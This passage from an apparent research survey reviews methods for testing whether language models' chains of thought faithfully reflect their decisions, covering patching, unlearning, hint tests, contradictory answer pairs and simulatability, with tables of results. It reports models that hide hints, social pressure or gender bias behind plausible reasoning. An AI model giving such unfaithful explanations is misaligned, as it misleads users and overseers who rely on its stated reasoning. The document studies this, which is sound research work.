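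Qwen3-4B scored zero in this test, although about three quarters of its steps were load-bearing in the lookup task. The zero is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model may read the reasoning in an early layer and move the information to other positions, where a patch in a later layer cannot reach it.

### Removing a step from the weights

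A model may ignore the words of Step 2 but still have used the same consideration to reach its answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, test for this by changing the weights. They have a model write a chain of thought, which they split into sentences. For one sentence at a time, they train the model further to make that sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, less likely. A second training goal keeps the model's predictions on sentences from other questions close to the original ones.

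The researchers then ask the changed model for an answer without any reasoning. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful. As a softer measure, they record how much probability the original answer loses. They test only questions the model originally answered the same way with and without reasoning, because otherwise they could not assume that both answers rest on the same grounds.

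To check that the training was precise, the researchers had each changed model answer 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset, and scores on a general exam hardly changed. The table compares unlearning with Lanham and colleagues' test, which inserts a mistake into the text, on three of the five datasets.

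| Model | Science: unlearning | Science: mistake | General knowledge: unlearning | General knowledge: mistake | Misconceptions: unlearning | Misconceptions: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% | 85.7% | 32.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 39.1% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 49.7% | 29.1% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0% | 31.6% | 48.2% | 30.2% | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 68.5% | 25.0% |

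Unlearning changed the answer more often than text editing did in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, by contrast, text editing gave higher figures than the internal test. Text editing is therefore not a reliable upper bound on every kind of faithfulness.

Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because a model may have several valid lines of reasoning and unlearning may fail to remove the one it used. But side effects could inflate the figures. If unlearning one sentence changes 3% of unrelated answers, and these changes are independent, then about 14% of five-sentence chains would count as faithful by accident.

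The method would also suit some steps of the occupation example better than others. Step 3 names 15-2051, so unlearning it could change the answer just by making that code harder to produce. Step 2 is mostly a judgement about one advertisement, and the weights don't store that judgement the way they might store a fact about data scientists.

The researchers also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning the step, so by this measure readers are poor judges of which steps matter.

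### Concepts behind the direct and the reasoned answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compare the model's internal states when it answers at once with those when it answers after a chain of thought. They take the state at the position of the answer in both runs and pass it through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a state down into a small number of active features. They treat these features as concepts. Some concepts are active in both runs, and the researchers subtract these from the state in the direct run:

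$$\Delta p=P(\text{answer}\mid r)-P(\text{answer}\mid r-\text{shared concepts})$$

Here *r* is the original state. A Δ*p* of 0.5 means the answer's probability fell by 50 percentage points. The table gives averages over layers, next to a control that removes random concepts active only in the direct run.

| Model | Logic: shared | Logic: random | Easy science: shared | Easy science: random | Maths: shared | Maths: random |
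|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The shared concepts clearly affect the direct answer, but the control is weaker than it looks. On the logic questions, Llama averaged 13.4 shared concepts and only 4.2 that were active in the direct run alone, so the control cannot have removed as many. Removing the strongest concepts, shared or not, lowered the probability about as much as removing the shared ones, so the shared concepts may matter because they are strong, whatever their connection to the reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models also appear to be base versions without instruction tuning.

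Δ*p* can be high even when the written reasoning doesn't mention the concepts. Wang and colleagues found important shared concepts that never appeared in the chain of thought. In a small comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Δ*p* correlated at only about 0.10 with text-editing scores and 0.25 with unlearning.

Other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether the tests measure the same thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied two tests to the same explanations. The Llama models did better on unlearning, while Gemma 3 4B did better when the test replaced the reasoning with dots. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between tests. Training small models to do better on unlearning also raised their scores on text-based tests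 in 47 of 55 comparisons.

### What would count as a faithful elimination

Applied to Step 2 of the occupation example, the four tests would look for different results.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing patch | Copies states from a run that kept 15-1 over those at "15-2" | The answer moves to a code under 15-1 |
| Drop and control | Copies states from a run without reasoning over all of Step 2 | 15-2051 loses more probability than after random patches |
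| Unlearning | Trains the model to make the words of Step 2 less likely | The model's direct answer is no longer 15-2051 |
| Concept grounding | Removes concepts active in both the direct and the reasoned answer | 15-2051 loses much more probability than after removing random concepts |

Only the first two tests require the model to use the written step. A model that chose 15-2051 before writing anything could still pass the other two if its justification drew on the same considerations as its answer. Concept grounding also covers the reasoning as a whole, so a researcher would have to identify which concepts represent the two groups before applying it to Step 2.

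None of the tests distinguishes dropping one branch from keeping another. This hardly matters when only 15-1 and 15-2 are left, but in Step 1 the model claims to drop every major group except 15. A patch that moves the answer from group 15 to group 13 (business and financial operations) is no evidence that the model ever considered group 29 (healthcare practitioners).

### Where patching can mislead

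Suppose the advertisement and Step 2 can each lead the model to group 15-2 on its own. Overwriting Step 2 then changes nothing, because the advertisement still supplies the group. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model cannot use the step. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this redundancy to an OR gate and recommend patching in the opposite direction. The researcher corrupts both sources, restores the states at Step 2 alone and checks whether the right answer returns. Some models also have backup components that take over when a patch disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss.

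Restoring an answer can also be misleading, as an experiment by Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* illustrates. They copied the model's internal state at a single word of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to solve a maths problem without showing steps. Without such a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems in these runs, but for 99.5% of the problems at least one patch led to the right answer. The researchers conclude that a single state can hold enough information to solve the problem.

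However, the researchers tried every word at about half of the layers, and one success was enough. Some patches also made the model write out its reasoning. States from the first quarter of the chain worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% for Llama), even though more of the calculation is complete by the last quarter. Some patches may therefore have prompted the model to reason instead of giving it the solution. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random ones of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

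Patches can also create internal states that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a circle. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost gives a point outside the circle, about 1.41 times the radius from the centre. This is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers. But the paper shows, in artificial examples, that an unnatural state can activate a pathway the model does not normally use and still produce the answer the researcher predicted.

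Copying a whole state is safer in one respect, because the model produced that state itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that the copied state may not fit its new context and recommends running control patches with unrelated states.

The result can depend on which layer is changed. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, the effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, while Wang and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle to late layers of most models. The two findings are compatible because the tests change different positions. Information from a written step passes to later words in the early layers, so changing the step's own states after that has no effect. The information then gathers at the position of the answer, where changes in late layers can still affect the answer.

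Wang and colleagues found that, even at one position, Δ*p* differed by up to 0.3 between adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B, whose average Δ*p* on the logic questions was only 0.15. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one with the largest effect will therefore overstate how much the model relies on Step 2. Choosing the layer on one set of advertisements and measuring the effect on another would avoid this.

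## What explanations leave out

Editing and patching test the steps a model wrote, so they cannot reveal an influence the model left out, such as a recruiter's remark. To find an omission, researchers change something in the prompt, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers introduce the influence themselves, so they know what the explanation should mention. The approach goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the study compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the final answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

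Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a hint test on 12 open-weight models trained to reason at length. It used 498 multiple-choice questions from a broad exam and a graduate-level science test, and went as follows:

1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random and asks again, with a hint that points to that option.
3. The researcher keeps the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
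4. A classifier reads the model's reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The rate is how often the model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

Step 3 is needed because an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that did not affect the answer. Suppose a prompt says that a colleague would choose 15-2051 for the data scientist post. A model that gives this code with or without the remark may be right not to mention it, and so may a model that gives 15-2041 despite the remark. Dividing by all 100 answers would count these omissions as failures.

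The filter wrongly drops cases where the hint made the model more confident in an answer it already preferred. It can also keep cases where the answer would have changed anyway, because almost any added text can change a close decision and Young asked each version of a question only once.

### Which hints models acknowledge

The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged each type of hint, averaged over all 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4, a large closed model, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

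| Type of hint | What the prompt claims | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
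| Unethical | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models mentioned social pressure least often, meaning an expert's opinion or an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Young had expected the metadata and grader hints to go unmentioned most often. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, while deferring to others conflicts with training to reason independently. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

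Only two of the 12 models are known to be small. OLMo-3-7B-Think acknowledged the hint in 56.9% of the cases where it changed its answer, and Nemotron-Nano-9B in 60.9%, so by this measure both left out a decisive influence about 40% of the time.

The results also depend on which part of the output is classified. These models write a long reasoning text and then a final answer for the user. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young describes this as suppression, though short final answers would produce the same gap. Either way, someone who reads only a three-step justification in the final answer will miss much of what is acknowledged in the reasoning text.

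### Three scores for the same reasoning

In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the reasoning behind the 10,276 changed answers from this experiment in three ways. A keyword search looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". A two-stage method accepted every keyword match and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Claude Sonnet 4 separately judged whether the answer depended on the hint in every case.

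| Model | Parameters | Keywords | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
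| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| **Nemotron-Nano-9B** | 9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| **OLMo-3-7B** | 7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All | | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Much of the disagreement between the two-stage method and Sonnet is about what counts as an acknowledgement. A model may write "the professor thinks C, but let me check" and then argue for C on other grounds, which mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason. On the professor hints, the two-stage method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Sonnet rejected 883 cases that the two-stage method accepted, and the reverse happened twice.

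No single figure can therefore measure a model's faithfulness. OLMo-3-7B's rate is between 57% and 80%, and Nemotron's is between 38% and 67%. Even their order is uncertain, because OLMo scores 33 points higher than Nemotron on keywords but 4 points lower on Sonnet's verdicts. *Lie to Me* states that the ranking of models is stable across classifiers, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the two-stage method and seventh by Sonnet's.

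Young did not check the three scores against human labels, so none of them can be treated as the true one. The panel also received only 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, or roughly 1,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B's typical reasoning ran to 3,818 tokens, so the panel would have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

### How far a hint moves the answer

Asking each question once shows whether an answer changed, but not how strongly the hint pushed. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the push in three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. Each model reasoned through 800 exam questions hundreds of times, with and without a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The share of runs that ended in C gave the probability of that answer, which the researchers converted to log-odds:

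$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{shift}=\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{hint}})-\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{no hint}})$$

Hints from a given source shifted an option by roughly the same amount on average, whether the option started at 10%, 90% or anywhere in between. They also left the proportions among the other options nearly unchanged.

The table shows the average shifts for two of the models and the effect each shift would have on an option that starts at 10%. The "predictor" rows come from a smaller set of 200 questions.

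| Who suggests the option | Qwen: shift | Qwen: 10% becomes | Gemma: shift | Gemma: 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor | 3.86 | 84% | 3.42 | 77% |
| The user's dog | 2.40 | 55% | 2.08 | 47% |
| A predictor that is right 25% of the time | 2.70 | 62% | 1.59 | 35% |
| A predictor that is never right | 2.00 | 45% | 1.72 | 38% |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model | 0.44 | 15% | 0.44 | 15% |

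With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its advice should have no effect. If a predictor is never right, the probability of the hinted option should fall to zero. Both models still moved towards the hinted option. They can respond to negation, since "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" produced shifts of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But they did not infer from the stated accuracy that they should discount the advice.

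Persuasiveness varied a lot between questions, which the averages don't show. The dog and a friend tended to be persuasive on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, so some decisions are easier to sway whatever the source.

Guo and colleagues measured influence but did not count how often the reasoning disclosed it. Some of it did, including a case where SmolLM3's reasoning was that the user was probably not an expert, "but their dog is".

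### A cue at the first level

In a hierarchy, a hint does the most damage at the top. Suppose the data scientist advertisement ends with the remark "The hiring manager sees this as a business and finance post", and the model writes this invented justification:

> The work helps management make decisions about customers, so I keep group 13 and drop the other major groups. The job concerns business operations, not accounts or lending, so I then keep 13-1 and drop 13-2. The post involves customer surveys and predicting what customers will do, so I drop management analysts, 13-1111, and choose market research analysts, 13-1161, as my answer.

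Suppose that without the remark the model would give group 15 a probability of 85%, group 13 10% and all other groups together 5%. If the remark affects the model as much as the dog affected Qwen on average, group 13 rises to 55% and group 15 falls to 42.5%. Dropping group 15 rules out 15-2051, whereas the same remark at the last level would at worst have led to a neighbouring occupation such as statisticians.

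Steps 2 and 3 are sensible choices within group 13, so they read well, and they may be faithful. A researcher who scored each step separately might pass two of the three. All three could pass an editing test, since changing Step 1 back to group 15 would probably change the answer. The researcher would have to remove the manager's remark to find out what decided Step 1.

Making a separate call for each level would not help. If the program shows the remark only in the first call, the later calls have no remark to disclose, so their reasons can be complete. But the finished record would still contain two sound steps under a branch that the model chose because of the remark.

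### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests are too strict because they count any unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. That standard assumes that a short written explanation could capture everything in the model's computation. An explanation that leaves out a factor may still be accurate about the factors it names. This is a fair objection to calling the whole justification unfaithful, but it is weaker when the omitted factor reversed the answer, as in Step 1 above.

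*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, instead treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses when a task needs one. A model can take in a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect its chain of thought to mention the hint. If the model has to work to decipher the hint, some of that work should appear there.

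METR gave large models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others required a calculation or had to be pieced together from an exchange of emails. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Young's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. A separate detector, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not.

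These results are only limited reassurance about the occupation example. The manager's remark is a trivial clue, the kind METR's models often failed to mention. METR's detector did well even on trivial clues, but it was tested on problems too hard for the models, where an answer without a proper derivation stands out. Plausible reasons for choosing group 13 are easy to find, so the text might contain nothing suspicious. METR also didn't test small models, and it used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues more often.

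A hint may also influence the reasoning without replacing it. At each sentence, a model can stress different duties, recall different facts or reconsider. A hint could make sentences favouring one option slightly more likely each time, until the accumulated reasons lead to that option. If so, Step 1 gives a reason the model really used, and omits only why the model stressed management decisions over programming. A researcher could test this by copying the opening sentences into a prompt without the remark and letting the model continue. If it still tends towards group 13, those sentences carry some of the hint's influence.

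The constant shift that Guo and colleagues found fits the view that hints nudge a model's reasoning, because the hint adds to the model's existing preferences instead of overriding them. It does not confirm this view, since a model that ignored its own reasoning could show the same pattern in its answers. Many small nudges can add up to a large effect, as when a professor's opinion takes an option from 10% to 84%. If hints usually work this way, looking for gaps in the model's logic will rarely expose them.

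### Contradictory answers

Planted hints are artificial, and a model may have biases that no researcher planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases using 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". They removed ambiguous pairs, so that giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

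Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a pair of questions comparing the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was further south, it reasoned that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and 126 of 200 runs of the second. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice that the answers conflict.

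The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that kind leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

The rates ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The strict conditions miss weaker biases. The rates may also include false positives, since on average only 76% of the flagged pairs held up when the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates.

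Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the flagged pairs may have an innocent explanation, since rewording a question may change the facts a model recalls. But in 18% of these pairs, a typical model switched its argument while its facts stayed consistent. The models were mostly large, so these rates are weak evidence about small ones.

The method would be easy to apply to eliminations. A researcher could ask "Does this job fit 15-1 better than 15-2?" and then ask again with the two groups swapped. A model that tends to answer no would reject both groups and give a plausible reason each time.

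*Would this change your answer?* (2026) altered prompts to see which changes affected behaviour, and found that the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model, could leave out important parts of a decision. In some cases the model gave no false cause, but a reader still could not have predicted its action from what it wrote.

### Stated and actual weights

An explanation can also include the right factors but misstate their importance. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models then said which attribute had mattered most.

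To infer the actual weights, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *d* is option A's advantage over option B on attribute *f*, from −2 to 2, and *β* is the weight the model's choices imply for that attribute. Multiplying the two gives the attribute's contribution. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, it contributes 1.5. If safety has a weight of 0.8 and an advantage of 2, it contributes 1.6, so safety contributes most to this choice even though efficacy usually matters more.

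On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices across all the models, but the attribute named in a model's explanation matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0% of the time. The table averages the three topics for the two small models.

| Model | Choices predicted | Named attribute matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 83.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 81.5% | 69.0% |
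| Ministral-3-14B, instruction-tuned version | 77.1% | 56.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B, reasoning version | 65.3% | 43.6% |

By a rough calculation, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its chosen option would name the driver about half the time. This is higher than one in four because the driver has to be an attribute on which the predicted option is better, and often only one or two qualify. Many mismatches, however, are near-ties. The disagreement rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

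The regression is only a model of the choices, so Freedman and Toni also tested its results by removing attributes from the prompt. In the 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The attributes that models named were often relevant, but frequently not the ones that mattered most. In the occupation example, Step 3 might cite programming when the word "data" influenced the choice more.

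### Influences by concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to search a whole prompt for influences that a model's explanation omits. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and chooses the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swap only the genders, it chooses the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cite age, traits and skills, but never gender.

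The method generalises this swap. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. The causal effect of concept *C* is the average change in the distribution of answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\text{answer}\mid \text{question with } c')\,\Vert\,P(\text{answer}\mid \text{question})\bigr)$$

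The sum runs over the *n* alternative values *c′* of the concept, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two probability distributions differ. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across all concepts, so a high score means that explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the model's choices and omit those that don't.

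Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is a small open model. On questions designed to reveal social bias, all three gave explanations that hid the influence of their safety measures. Earlier work on the same questions had not reported this.

Applied to the job advertisement, the method might give these invented results:

| Concept | Causal effect | Cited in explanations |
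|---|---|---|
| Main task (building models) | 0.60 | 95% |
| Programming in Python | 0.20 | 80% |
| Yearly survey | 0.05 | 40% |
| Employer's industry (a bank) | 0.50 | 0% |

The correlation is 0.07 over all four concepts but 0.87 over the first three alone. The low value correctly indicates a problem, and the table shows that the problem is the bank. The score therefore depends on a complete list of concepts. The second model draws its list from the content of the question, so it could easily miss an influence such as the order in which the prompt lists the major groups.

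## How well explanations predict behaviour, and the effect of model size

People often read an explanation to predict what a model will do next. In the invented justification for the data scientist post, Step 3 gives programming as a reason for dropping statisticians, so a reader would expect the model to answer "statistician" if the same advertisement did not ask for programming. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer make such predictions. A researcher can measure it by comparing the observer's predictions with the model's answers, without planting a hint or listing every possible influence.

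### Simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability for 18 models. Their questions have two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave the company. For a medical question, the test goes as follows:

1. The model answers a question about one patient and explains its answer.
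2. The researchers pick a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both patients and the first answer, and predicts the model's answer for the second patient.
4. The predictor reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The model answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

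The researchers used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. They calculated two figures for each model:

$$\text{gain}=a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}},\qquad \text{normalised gain}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *a* is the predictors' average accuracy with or without the explanation. The normalised gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the error rate without explanations. For Qwen 3 1.7B, accuracy rose from 66.17% to 71.50%, a gain of 5.33 points. Without explanations the predictors were wrong 33.83% of the time, so the normalised gain is 5.33 / 33.83 = 15.8%. A value of 100% would mean perfect predictions with explanations, and a negative value would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

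| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
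| Qwen 3 32B (larger) | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (larger) | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

On average, every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalised gain of all 18 models, although several larger models scored too close to it for the difference to mean much. Even with its explanations, almost two thirds of the prediction errors remained.

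The averages don't show some failures. In one dataset of dilemmas, a car must hit one of two groups. Explanations from the two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models lowered the predictors' accuracy on these dilemmas, and Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain was −30.4%. An example from GPT-5.2 shows how this can happen. The car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that it avoids taking action when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve despite this explanation.

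Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 6% to 9% for the larger models they list. Some of these predictors would presumably have been wrong without the explanation too.

In the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long. This contrasts with Young's hint tests, where the final answers mentioned far fewer hints than the reasoning did. A short explanation may state the main criteria clearly and still leave out an unusual influence.

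These percentages come from questions with two possible answers, so they do not apply directly to a tree with a thousand leaves. A researcher could apply the method to occupations by changing one or two duties in each advertisement and scoring the predictions separately at each level. The scores might show, for instance, that Step 3 helps to predict the occupation but Step 1 adds nothing beyond the answer itself.

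### Whether the gain requires self-knowledge

An explanation can help an observer even if the model has no insight into itself. The predictors in this experiment too often predicted a different answer for the second case, a bias that almost any sensible explanation might reduce. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 12% to 20% with it. The two strongest predictors, which had less of this bias, gained about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 to 12 for the others.

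As a stricter test, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family for the same answer to the same question. The average normalised gain fell only from 24.8% to 20.8% for the Qwen 3 models and from 28.6% to 27.8% for the Gemma 3 models. Other models' explanations provided about 84% of the gain for Qwen and 97% for Gemma. Both averages include the larger models in each family.

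The remaining difference is small but statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors were right when they were given the model's own explanation and wrong when they were given the other model's.

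In a summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about themselves in training. An even simpler possibility is that a model that associates short service with leaving will mention it in its explanations and also act on it in other cases, without observing anything about itself. In any case, an outsider who sees only the question and the answer can achieve most of the gain. A different model could probably write a justification for 15-2051 that predicts a small model's next answers almost as well as the small model's own justification does.

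### Asking what would change the answer

A model can also predict its own behaviour through a counterfactual self-explanation, in which it describes or writes a changed input that would have led it to a different answer. An example is "If the advertisement did not ask for Python, I would have chosen 15-2041." The prediction is easy to check by making the change and asking the model again.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models. Each model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to reverse that label, and then labelled the edited version. In a second task, the label was whether a statement follows from a short text. The table shows how often the edit changed the model's label with the researchers' basic prompt.

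| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (larger) | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (larger) | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (larger) | 94.0% | 93.7% |

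Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points. But on film reviews, most of the improvement happens among the small models. Llama gains 77 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and fewer than 3 between 8 and 70 billion.

It is unclear how much of this improvement is in self-knowledge. A 1B model may fail because it is poor at editing text, not because it lacks self-knowledge. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review would change almost any model's label, so a model can succeed with only an ordinary understanding of what makes a review positive.

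Another prompt made the model list the words responsible for its label before editing them. Compared with the basic prompt, in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task this brought the edits closer to the words human annotators had marked as evidence. The share of edits that changed the label rose in only 11 combinations. Asking a model for its reasons first can therefore bring its edits closer to human judgement without making them a better guide to the model's behaviour.

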